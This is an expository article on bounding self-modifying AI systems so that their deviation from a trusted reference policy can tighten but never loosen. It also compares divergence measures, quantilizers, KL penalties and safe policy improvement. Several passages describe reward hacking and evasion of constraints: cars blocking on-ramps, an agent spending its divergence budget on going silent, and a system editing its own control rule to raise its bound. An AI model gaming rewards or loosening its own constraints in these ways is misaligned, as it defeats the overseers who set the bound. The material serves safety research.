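# Self-modification within a bound that can tighten but never loosen

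## What the constraint says

Self-modification is a system's capacity to change the rules by which it will later act, whether those rules are in source code, learned parameters, stored instructions or the tools it calls. This capacity lets a system keep improving after its designers have finished with it, but the system can also drift away from the behaviour they tested. To limit this drift, the designers can pick a reference behaviour they trust and set a limit on how far the system may depart from it. The limit can tighten over time but never loosen, and the system may change itself freely within it. The idea draws on reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from rewards), authorization theory in computer security, and work on agents that reason about their own future versions.

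Drift can pass from one version to the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a second program kept revising an agent's instructions. Some tasks in a poisoned benchmark used self-signed security certificates, and the revising program reacted by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Anyone who compared a late version only with its immediate predecessor could miss the fault, since both carried the instruction, but a comparison with the original would reveal it.

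### Policies, returns and self-modification

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a program that handles refund requests for a shop might respond to a routine request by referring the customer to staff with probability 0.90, paying the refund itself with probability 0.09, and closing the customer's account as fraudulent with probability 0.01. Its full policy has a list like this for every situation the program can meet.

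Reinforcement learning ranks policies by their return. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses the standard definition, which is the expected sum of all future rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step from now on adds up to 10.

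In the usual model of an agent, actions affect only the world. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) adds a second part to each action, the name of the policy the agent will use at the next step. An agent that always names its current policy never modifies itself. The paper's main example is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. But the definition also covers a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock, because the damage changes how the rover will act afterwards.

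Everitt and colleagues also modelled agents that rewrite their goals. A new goal affects the world through the policy it leads to, so a limit on policies catches the rewrite as soon as behaviour changes. It does not catch a new goal that leaves behaviour unchanged for now.

Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in their model because their policies take the agent's whole history as the situation. A learning algorithm is then a single fixed policy whose choices vary as the history lengthens. One check of that policy covers all the learning it will ever do, though over an enormous range of situations. Schulman and colleagues instead take the present state as the situation, so each round of learning yields a new policy that needs its own check. Defining the situation as the present state makes the constraint easier to state.

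### Four parts and a short proof

The constraint has these parts:

- a reference policy ρ, the trusted behaviour from which designers measure deviation;
- a domain D, the set of situations over which the limit has to hold;
- a deviation measure d, a function that gives the distance between two lists of action probabilities;
- a bound ε, the largest deviation allowed.

Write πₜ for the system's policy after t modifications, and πₜ(·|s) for its list of action probabilities in situation s. The constraint is then

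d(πₜ(·|s), ρ(·|s)) ≤ εₜ for every s in D, and εₜ₊₁ ≤ εₜ for every t.

The left half of the constraint keeps the current policy near the reference ρ, and the right half lets the bound tighten but never loosen. The policy must stay near ρ in every situation, so one that matches ρ in a million situations but departs too far from it in one breaks the constraint.

It follows that no later policy can be further than ε₀ from the reference ρ anywhere in D. Each bound is no larger than the one before it, so by induction εₜ ≤ ε₀ for every t. Since πₜ lies within εₜ of ρ, it also lies within ε₀. Let Πₜ be the set of policies that the constraint permits at step t. Lowering the bound can only remove policies from this set, so Π₀ contains Π₁, which contains Π₂, and so on. Any policy the system adopts later was therefore already in Π₀.

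The proof requires ρ, D and d to stay fixed. It holds even if d is not symmetric, however capable the system is, and nobody has to predict which modifications the system will propose. Schulman and colleagues also limit each update, but they measure it from the previous policy. Ten steps of 0.10, each measured from the step before, can take a program from never paying refunds to always paying them.

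The proof also requires that the system cannot change the rule εₜ₊₁ ≤ εₜ. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) separates three targets of self-modification: a local rule of behaviour, the control rule or mechanism that governs it, and the criterion of evaluation. A tighten-only bound restrains the local rule, but a system that can edit the control rule could set a larger ε. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) makes the related point that an agent that can change which edits it accepts may maintain its short-term performance while later corrections become less effective. The definition bars the system from raising the bound but allows its operators to do so. If they do, the induction starts again from the new value and guarantees nothing tighter.

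The constraint sets no separate limit on the size of a single change. Two policies can each lie within ε of the reference but on opposite sides of it, so with an ordinary distance a single modification may move the system by as much as 2ε.

### Three measures of deviation

Let the reference be the refund program's original behaviour, ρ = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), where the entries are for refer, refund and close, in that order. After some self-modification, the program adopts π = (0.82, 0.17, 0.01), which shifts eight percentage points from referring customers to refunding them.

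Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists, which here is (0.08 + 0.08 + 0) / 2 = 0.08. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event, so the frequency of any one kind of outcome here will shift by at most eight percentage points. Schulman and colleagues take the maximum of this distance over all states, which is the form the constraint requires. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same worst-case form, also measured from the current policy.

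KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, with the average taken under the first policy. For π against ρ, it is 0.82 × ln(0.82/0.90) + 0.17 × ln(0.17/0.09) + 0, or about 0.032. For ρ against π, it is about 0.027. As *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* notes, KL divergence is not symmetric and does not obey the triangle inequality, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. The nesting proof still holds as long as the designers use one order throughout.

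A likelihood-ratio cap limits how many times more probable any action may become than under the reference. The probability of a refund has risen from 0.09 to 0.17, a factor of about 1.9, and no other action has become more likely. π therefore satisfies a cap of 2 but not a cap of 1.5. The cap has the form d ≤ ε when d is the largest log-ratio and ε is the logarithm of the cap. *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) gives the formula for d.

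The choice between these measures can reverse a verdict. Suppose the program had instead moved to π′ = (0.90, 0.02, 0.08), shifting seven percentage points from refunds to account closures.

| Measure | π = (0.82, 0.17, 0.01) | π′ = (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance from ρ | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| KL divergence, new policy against ρ | 0.032 | 0.136 |
| KL divergence, ρ against new policy | 0.027 | 0.115 |
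| Largest likelihood ratio | 1.9 | 8 |

π′ is closer to ρ than π is by total variation, but about four times further away by KL divergence and much further away by likelihood ratio. If wrongly closing an account costs the shop 100 and nothing else costs anything, the expected cost per request is 1 under ρ, 1 under π and 8 under π′.

The cap is useful in practice because it limits expected cost. When costs are never negative, a policy that makes no action more than c times as likely as the reference does has at most c times the reference's expected cost, because each term of the sum grows by at most that factor. A cap of 2 holds the shop's expected cost to 2, while a total variation bound of 0.10 would let it reach 11, since the program could move all ten percentage points of probability to closures. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states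 the cap as a lemma about quantilizers, Jessica Taylor's design for an agent that ranks the reference policy's actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so picking from the top tenth gives a cap of 10.

The cap has a gap too, because it never stops an action from becoming rarer. If the action at nine per cent in the middle of the list were double-checking with a colleague, a program under a cap of 2 could stop doing it altogether.

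The measures also treat actions that the reference never takes differently. A cap on the probability ratio and a bound on the KL divergence of the new policy from ρ both rule these actions out, because the ratio would be infinite. A total variation bound lets the system take them with probability up to ε.

A bound on one measure sometimes implies a bound on another. A cap of c keeps the KL divergence at or below ln c. This follows from the theorem in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) that a family of divergences, which includes KL and the largest log-ratio, never decreases as its order rises. KL in turn limits total variation through Pinsker's inequality, which says that the square of the total variation distance is at most half the KL divergence. Designers who want total variation below 0.10 can therefore impose a KL bound of 0.02. That bound is stricter than they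 need, because π has a total variation of only 0.08 and would still fail it. These implications do not hold in reverse. An action with a reference probability of one in a million can become fifty thousand times more likely while total variation stays at about 0.05.

### Tightening can force a retreat

Suppose that the designers use total variation and begin with ε = 0.10. The constraint allows π, which is 0.08 from the reference ρ. If the bound then drops to 0.05, π is no longer allowed, even though it has not changed, and the program has to move back by at least 0.03. It can do this by blending 62.5 per cent of π with 37.5 per cent of ρ. The result, (0.85, 0.14, 0.01), is exactly 0.05 from ρ, so the program loses three-eighths of the change in behaviour that it had acquired.

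A tighten-only bound therefore limits future changes and can also force the system to undo past changes that were permitted when it made them. The system always has a permitted option, because the reference policy has zero deviation from itself and so satisfies every bound down to ε = 0. Designers who want to avoid forced reversals can lower the bound only as far as the system's current distance from the reference policy, here 0.08, which prevents further deviation without undoing any existing changes.

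### Two things called monotonic

Both the literature on reinforcement learning and the recent work on self-improving agents use the word "monotonic", and they attach it to different quantities. In a tighten-only constraint the bound never grows. Schulman and colleagues mean that the value never falls: their idealised algorithm yields a sequence of policies in which each has a return at least as high as the one before. At every round it maximises a quantity that never exceeds the true return and equals it at the current policy, so any gain in that quantity is a gain in return. (The practical version rests on approximations, and the authors claim only that it "tends to" improve monotonically.)

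Neither property implies the other, and the refund program shows both failures. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for each refund it pays and nothing otherwise, γ is 0.9, and its choices don't affect which requests come next. The return is then ten times the probability of a refund, or 0.9 under ρ and 1.7 under π. When the bound drops from 0.10 to 0.05, the policy's refund probability drops to 0.14 and its return to 1.4, so the value falls even though the bound never grew.

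The opposite failure can occur if the program raises its refund probability from 0.09 to 0.17, then 0.40, then 0.90, each time making referrals less likely. Its return rises at every step, from 0.9 to 9, but its total variation distance from ρ also rises, to 0.08, 0.31 and 0.81. If an operator kept raising ε to allow these changes, the system would improve monotonically but have no effective constraint. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe a similar pattern called safety-property erosion, in which successive updates weaken a once reliable constraint while task performance improves. Their example is a fine-tuned model that becomes more capable but less reliable at refusing harmful requests.

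A system can have both properties if the bound never drops below the current policy's distance from ρ. The system can then always keep its current policy, so if it changes only when its return will rise, it never has to accept a lower return.

### Precursors, and four ways to draw the bound

No published work appears to state the whole constraint, and its parts come from several literatures. The closest statement is in Soni's *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents under a rule of "monotone tightening". The system may make its own policy stricter without approval, but only a person can approve a change that makes it looser. Proposals that fail to predict their effects are closed automatically.

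"Policy" here means a set of rules about permitted actions, and Soni specifies no reference policy and no deviation measure. Soni's rule therefore differs from a bound on deviation, because a stricter policy can be further from the reference. A refund program that refers every customer to staff is as strict as such a program can be, but its total variation distance from ρ is 0.10, so a bound of 0.05 forbids it. Soni's rule lets a system move gradually towards refusing everything, while a bound on deviation limits excessive caution as well as excessive boldness.

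Other precursors cover smaller parts of the idea. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), a paper on AI in banking, proposes a "drift budget" that limits the total change in a system's parameters over many cycles of modification. The remaining budget can only shrink. But it measures changes in parameters, and a small parameter change may alter behaviour a great deal. Changes that are later reversed also still count against the budget. The proposal is theoretical so far; the paper gives preliminary figures and calls for a dedicated study of at least 50 cycles per run. *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (2026) describes Progent, an existing permission system for agents, which distinguishes updates that narrow an agent's permissions from updates that expand them and sends the expansions to an approver.

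Researchers have defined the bound in four main ways. KL regularization, which Cohen, Hutter and colleagues examine in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), keeps a learning system's action probabilities close to those of a trusted policy. Safe policy improvement limits the loss of return rather than the choice of actions, and allows a new policy only if, with high probability, its return is at least that of the reference policy minus a stated margin. An effect ceiling fixes what the system may bring about, however it modifies itself, on the principle in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) that "creating capabilities must not confer authority". An acceptance gate accepts or rejects each proposed modification separately, using either formal proof or statistical tests like those in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), which control the rate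 of mistaken acceptances over many rounds.

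## Staying close to a trusted policy

The most direct bound is one on behaviour itself, because nobody then has to define good behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated road network in which a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The designers want short journeys for everyone and reward the cars for average speed, which is a reasonable proxy as long as people drive in the usual way. When training optimises hard for that reward, the cars learn to block the on-ramps to the highway. Highway traffic then moves freely and average speed rises, but drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

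A tight enough limit on deviation from ordinary human driving rules out blocking ramps, since people hardly ever stop on a ramp for good. A specific rule against blocking ramps would have helped only if someone had thought of it in advance.

Suppose any given harmful event has probability h under the reference policy ρ over an episode, meaning one complete run of the task. If the total variation distance between the new policy's distribution over whole episodes and ρ's is at most δ, the event has probability at most h + δ under the new policy. If no episode is more than c times as likely under the new policy as under ρ, the event has probability at most ch. Both bounds hold for every event, including events that nobody has listed. The designers need to trust only that ρ rarely causes harm. As Cohen and colleagues put it, ρ has to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue and need not be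 good in every sense.

Optimization strengthens the case for staying close to ρ. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey et al., 2019) shows that a system maximizing risk-adjusted return is disproportionately likely to choose an unethical strategy, even when few of the available strategies are unethical, unless its objective sufficiently accounts for that risk. Random departures from ρ would seldom land on such strategies, but a search for the highest score finds them more often, because a strategy may score well partly by ignoring something the score leaves out. Keeping the system near ρ gives up some of the achievable score to avoid these strategies.

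### From action probabilities to returns

The basic constraint limits deviation in each situation separately, but harm can build up over many steps. The performance difference lemma connects the deviation in each situation to the accumulated harm. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the lemma and credits it to Kakade and Langford (2002).

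Let V(s) be the expected return from situation s when the system follows ρ. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return when it takes action a once and follows ρ from then on. The difference A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of a, the gain from deviating once. Write J(π) and J(ρ) for the two policies' returns from the same starting point. The lemma is

J(π) − J(ρ) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where a comes from π and s comes from the distribution of situations that π visits, with later visits discounted by γ. To prove it, note that the expected advantage at each step equals the expected reward, plus γ times the value of the next situation, minus the value of the present one. Multiply the term for step t by γᵗ and add the terms up. Every value after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel. The rewards add up to J(π), and the one value left over is J(ρ).

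Now suppose that π is within total variation ε of ρ in every situation, and that each reward lies between 0 and R. The average advantage under ρ itself is zero, so the average under π equals the sum over actions of (π(a|s) − ρ(a|s)) × Q(s, a). Since Q lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), moving a share ε of the probability can change this sum by at most εR/(1 − γ). Dividing by 1 − γ, as the lemma requires, gives

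|J(π) − J(ρ)| ≤ εR / (1 − γ)².

With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the right-hand side is 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100. The largest possible return, R/(1 − γ), is also 100, so the formula gives no guarantee for a system that deviates by at most one percentage point in any situation. The permitted loss is a fraction ε/(1 − γ) of the largest possible return. Keeping that fraction to a tenth requires ε = 0.001 at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001 at γ = 0.999.

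One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a single bad action can spoil everything after it, and the other because the system has many chances to take one. *Muesli* (2021), a paper on policy optimization, gives a related bound on how far the distribution of visited situations can shift. With the numbers above, that bound allows a shift of 1.98, where the largest possible shift is 2.

The formula somewhat overstates the worst-case loss. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step for ever under ρ, and a new policy has a one per cent chance at each step of switching it off permanently. The return falls from 100 to about 49.7. No policy within the limit can do worse, because the chance that it has chosen differently from ρ by step t can't grow faster than it does here. The worst case is therefore a loss of about half the return, which is still a poor guarantee for a deviation of one percentage point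 at each step.

### Quantilizers

A likelihood-ratio cap gives a better guarantee when designers apply it to a whole plan. The standard design, Taylor's 2016 quantilizer, samples from the top-scoring fraction q of the reference policy's actions, in proportion to their probabilities under that policy.

Its cap of 1/q follows from how it samples actions. It divides the probability of each action inside the top fraction by q, gives actions outside that fraction zero probability, and gives an action that straddles the edge the remaining probability, which is less than ρ(a)/q. So the new probability of any action a is at most ρ(a)/q and, as long as costs are never negative, the expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference's.

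The refund program can reach this limit. It scores 1 for a refund and 0 for anything else, and its reference policy refers with probability 0.90, refunds with probability 0.09 and closes accounts with probability 0.01. With q = 0.1, the top tenth contains all the refunds plus one percentage point from referring or closing, which tie at 0. If the tie breaks towards closing, the program pays refunds with probability 0.90 and closes accounts with probability 0.10. At 100 per wrongful closure, its expected cost is 10, ten times the reference's expected cost of 1.

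Taylor also proved that no other design does better when the designers know only that the reference's expected cost is at most k. Let c be the largest factor by which a rival design raises any action's probability above the reference's. If all of the cost falls on that action, the reference could still have an expected cost of k, and the rival would have ck. The guarantee therefore depends only on the largest ratio, and among designs with a ratio of at most 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest expected score. *Explained simply quantilizers* treats this theorem, rather than the general idea of staying near a safe policy, as the important part of the work.

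The proof holds only if the unscored part of performance is a cost. Carey considers the case where it can also be a benefit of any size. Then only exact imitation of the reference policy has a guarantee, because every other policy takes some action less often, and that action may be the valuable one.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three control tasks with a misleading score, using recordings of human play. In the hopping robot task, for instance, the score was forward lean, and the system trained only to maximize it leaned over and fell. The quantilizers did better than such systems on the true objective in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of the recordings, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including video pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

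Quantilizers present two practical difficulties. The first is training, which an exchange on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, calls an open problem. Designers can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N actions from the reference and taking the best, which makes no action more than N times as likely as under the reference, but a cap of 1,000 then requires 1,000 draws per decision. The second is repetition. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A cap of 1.1 at each step lets a particular sequence of actions become nearly 14,000 times as likely over 100 steps, so the cap has to cover the whole episode. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* works out such a version for decisions that unfold over many steps and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so the computation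 is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization.

### An event with probability one in a million

Suppose that a disaster has probability p = 0.000001 per episode under the reference policy, and that the designers allow a KL divergence of 1 nat over the episode. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.) The cheapest way to raise the disaster's probability to x is to leave the relative odds of everything else alone. The divergence is then

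x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

At x = 0.095, the first term is 0.095 × ln(95,000), or about 1.09, and the second is about −0.09, so they add up to about 1. The budget therefore allows a one-in-a-million disaster to happen in nearly one episode out of ten.

A likelihood-ratio cap of e, about 2.718, also corresponds to a limit of 1 nat, but on the largest log-ratio instead of the average. Under this cap, the disaster's probability can rise to at most 2.7 in a million. The χ² divergence lies between these two measures. It equals the average likelihood ratio under the new policy minus 1, so its matching limit is e − 1, or about 1.72.

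| Limit over the episode | Highest probability of the disaster | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 0.095 | 95,000 times |
| Total variation of 0.01 | 0.010 | 10,000 times |
| χ² divergence of 1.72 | 0.0013 | 1,300 times |
| Likelihood ratio of 2.718 | 0.0000027 | 2.7 times |

A KL budget tight enough to hold the probability of disaster to 2.7 in a million would leave the system almost unable to change. The designers would have to cut the budget to about a millionth of a nat, and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance from the trusted policy would then stay below about 0.0007.

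Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If a quantity has a heavy tail under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, then its average can be made arbitrarily large at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They focus on reward, but the theorem applies equally to costs. Suppose the probability of a cost above t is 1/t² for t of at least 1, so that the average cost is 2. Raising the probability that the cost exceeds one million to 1 in 10,000 takes a KL divergence of less than 0.002 nats and increases the average to about 200. A likelihood-ratio cap of e would keep the average below 5.5.

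Their experiments suggest that current reward models are not vulnerable to this attack. The open models they examined appeared to have light-tailed rewards. They also searched for text that one of these models would score abnormally high. The best they found was so improbable that using it one per cent of the time would put the policy 13.35 nats from the trusted one and raise the average reward by only about 0.03. These results concern reward scores, though, and real-world damage may be distributed quite differently.

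KL divergence still has an advantage over total variation because it rules out anything ρ never does. Cohen and colleagues prove that when a system maximizes reward under a total variation limit, only the reward-maximizing actions become more likely. Those are exactly the actions to fear in their setting, and the result holds even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

### A penalty is not a bound

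Developers fine-tune language models with a KL term, but in the usual form it is a penalty. As Kwa and colleagues give it, training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[U(π)] − β × KL(π ‖ ρ),

where U is the score from a reward model, a network fitted to human judgments, and β is the price of one nat of divergence. Nothing in this objective forbids any policy, and a system may deviate as far as it likes if the reward pays for it.

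For a single choice, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by e raised to the power U/β, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose β = 0.1 and an action has a reference probability of one in a million. If it scores 1 point more than every alternative, its probability rises to about 0.02. If it scores 2 points more, its probability rises to 0.998.

The penalty does imply a limit on how far the best policy can move from ρ. That policy must do at least as well on the objective as ρ itself, so its KL divergence from ρ cannot exceed its gain in reward divided by β. But the gain grows as the system gets better at finding high-scoring behaviour, so the limit loosens, which a tighten-only bound must never do. Raising β over time would not fix this unless β rose faster than the gains.

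Cohen and colleagues ran into the problem in practice. Once their agent found a strategy with high enough reward, the reward "swamped" the fixed penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They switched to a network designed to keep the total divergence below a set limit.

Reversing the order of the KL term does not turn it into a bound either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies models that collapse onto a single problem-solving strategy, analyses a penalty that takes the average under ρ. If the favoured strategy has a reference probability of 0.10, a reward lead of 90 times β gives it at least 99 per cent of the probability. The usual order requires a lead of only about 7 times β, so the reversed penalty is stronger, but a large enough reward lead still overrides it.

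Developers often adjust β to hit a target. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), for example, chose β so that the KL divergence preserved the model's helpfulness reward and kept the randomness of its output roughly constant. This brings the penalty closer to a bound, but the target is an average over the text the model produces, while the constraint has to hold in every situation in the domain.

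### Limiting where the system ends up

The return bound was vacuous because small changes in action can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a type 1 diabetes simulator whose reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. Training produces a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy. At any one moment the doses are similar, but over time the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

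The paper therefore compares policies by their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each situation. The return is the average reward under this distribution, divided by 1 − γ, so if two occupancy measures are within total variation δ of each other, the returns differ by at most δR/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.01 and the earlier numbers, the loss is at most 1 out of 100, whereas the same limit on action probabilities allowed a loss of half.

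Their main theorem uses χ² divergence and assumes that the score and the true reward have a correlation r over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. With both rewards in units of their standard deviation under the reference, the gain in true reward is at least

(gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

If r is 0.8 and the χ² divergence is 1, a policy that gains one unit of score gains at least half a unit of true reward. They also prove that almost no limit on action probabilities can give this kind of guarantee.

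To test the idea, they trained policies on a flawed score in five environments: traffic, a pandemic simulator, glucose control, a small grid world and language-model fine-tuning. They penalized divergence from the trusted policy in either action probabilities or occupancy, measured with either KL or χ² divergence, and ran each setting with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength, where higher is better.

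| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Score with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Either penalty prevents the collapse. On glucose control, patients do no better with the penalty on actions than under the reference policy, while the penalty on occupancy achieves most of the available improvement. In language-model fine-tuning, each response is a single choice, so occupancy and action probabilities are the same and only the choice of divergence matters. χ² reached 16.94 and KL reached 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy.

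These numbers are somewhat optimistic for every method, because the authors chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which designers would not have in practice. Occupancy penalties also did not do better in every variant. Penalizing only the situations visited, without the actions, gave −2.18 on traffic with χ², worse than either penalty on actions.

Occupancy is also harder to check. Anyone with access to the policy can compute its action probabilities in a given situation before it acts, but its occupancy depends on how the world responds. Laidlaw and colleagues had to estimate it by running both policies and training a second network to distinguish the situations each one reached. A gate that checks occupancy before deployment would need a simulator accurate enough to predict which situations the new policy would reach.

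### When the system searches for the gap

Some researchers object that a divergence budget protects against random error but not against an optimizer. If a self-modification made random changes, most of the differences allowed by a small budget would be harmless. But a system that searches for reward can use the entire budget on one change, and for any safe policy there may be an unsafe one that differs in only a few places.

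Cohen and colleagues observed an agent using its allowed divergence this way. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral, which made silence a safe source of reward. With a limit of 20 nats for an episode of 256 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), the agent used much of its allowed divergence early to switch to saying nothing. After that, silence added almost no divergence, because a model that has just seen several empty turns predicts another. The average was under 0.08 nats per token, which doesn't show how much the conversation had changed. When the researchers lengthened the episode without raising the total limit, the agent was silent at least as often. They recommend considering total divergence instead of divergence per token.

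The objection succeeds against KL divergence and total variation because both let a system leave most of its behaviour unchanged and use its whole allowance on one event. Making an event of probability p certain takes a KL divergence of ln(1/p), so an allowance of 13.8 nats is enough to guarantee a one-in-a-million event, and 20 nats is enough for one with odds of about one in 500 million. χ² divergence also lets a system concentrate its allowance, but rare events use up far more of it.

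Under a likelihood-ratio cap, the system cannot make any single event more than c times as likely as it is under ρ, however closely it copies ρ elsewhere. This answers the objection if two conditions hold. First, the cap must cover whole episodes, or occupancy, because caps on single steps multiply over an episode. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* uses occupancy. Its objective subtracts a multiple of the largest ratio between the two policies' visits to any state, as if an adversary could place the hidden cost wherever the system had increased its visits most. Second, the harm must already be rare under the reference policy, because a cap of 10 lets a probability of one in a million rise only to one in 100,000 but lets one in 20 rise to one in two.

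The cap that provides this protection also limits rare good actions as much as rare bad ones. If the reference policy would find a valuable new method once in a million episodes, a system under a cap of 10 will use it at most once in 100,000. To get the method into regular use, designers have to raise the cap to several hundred thousand, which also allows a one-in-a-million disaster to become regular.

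## Never doing worse than the reference policy

Safe policy improvement limits the loss of return, so it leaves room for the rare good actions that a cap on behaviour blocks. A refund program could even stop referring customers to staff altogether, as long as its return held up. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) writes the requirement as

P( J(π) ≥ J(ρ) − ζ ) > 1 − δ,

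where ζ is the margin and δ is now the probability that the guarantee fails.

Nobody knows the return of a policy that has never run, so the system has to infer it from experience with other policies. Most work in this field concerns how large a change that experience can support.

### Blending in a better policy

Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration, from 2002, starts by finding a greedy policy g, which takes the action with the highest estimated advantage in every situation. Switching to g at once is risky. The advantages assume a single deviation from ρ, but g deviates all the time and may reach situations in which its choices do badly. The algorithm therefore blends the two policies:

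π = (1 − α)ρ + αg.

The improvement it guarantees depends on α, as *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) explains. To see why, let G be the average advantage of g's choices over the situations that ρ visits, and let m be the largest average gain or loss from g's choices in any single situation. If the blend visited the same situations as ρ, the performance difference lemma would give a gain of αG/(1 − γ). By step t, however, the blend has followed g at least once with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, and from then on its situations may differ from ρ's. This can lower the expected advantage at step t by at most 2αm times that probability. Adding up the discounted terms gives

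J(π) − J(ρ) ≥ αG/(1 − γ) − 2α²γm/(1 − γ)².

The gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α², so a small enough blend always helps if G is positive. The guaranteed gain is largest at α = (1 − γ)G/(4γm), where it equals G²/(8γm). With γ = 0.99, G = 0.5 and m = 1, the best blend contains about 0.13 per cent of g and guarantees a gain of about 0.03, when the largest possible return is 100. At a blend of one per cent, the first term is 0.5 and the penalty is 1.98, so the formula no longer guarantees any gain.

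The method also needs unusual access to the environment. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that it cannot estimate the advantages precisely enough unless it can restart the environment at will in states drawn from a chosen distribution.

### What trust-region methods drop

Schulman and colleagues extended the bound from blends to any new policy. They replaced α with the largest total variation distance between the new and current policies in any state, and m with the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any single action. Let L(π) be the return that π would have if it visited the same situations as the current policy. Then

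J(π) ≥ L(π) − 4γmα²/(1 − γ)².

Since α² is never larger than the KL divergence, the same formula holds with the largest KL divergence in place of α². The idealised algorithm maximizes the right-hand side in each round, so its return never falls.

The penalty is very large, with a coefficient of 39,600 when γ = 0.99 and m = 1. Moving a share α of the probability in every state can raise L by at most 2αm/(1 − γ), or 200α, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if α is below about 0.005. This limits the change in any action's probability to about half a percentage point per round.

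Trust-region policy optimization, the practical algorithm, takes much larger steps by dropping the parts of the method that the proof needs. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on KL divergence, and it averages the divergence over the states visited instead of taking the maximum over all states. This average can stay small even if the policy changes completely in a rarely visited state. The algorithm also estimates advantages from samples and approximates both the objective and the divergence near the current policy. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* concludes that the algorithm "cannot be considered safe", and that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), its widely used successor, is even further from a safety guarantee.

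*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) recovers some of the theory for neural networks. It proves that updates within a defined neighbourhood of the current policy improve it monotonically, and links the quality of the guarantee to how well a learned model predicts transitions and rewards. On 57 Atari games, its algorithm matched or exceeded strong competitors, including PPO. All these methods measure each step from the latest policy, so they limit the loss per round but not the total change in behaviour.

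### Judging a new policy from old records

High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, tests a new policy π before it runs, using episodes already recorded under the reference policy ρ. The method multiplies each episode's return by the ratio of the episode's probability under π to its probability under ρ. The average of these weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of J(π). The method then calculates a lower confidence limit for J(π) and adopts the new policy if this limit is high enough. Otherwise, it keeps ρ.

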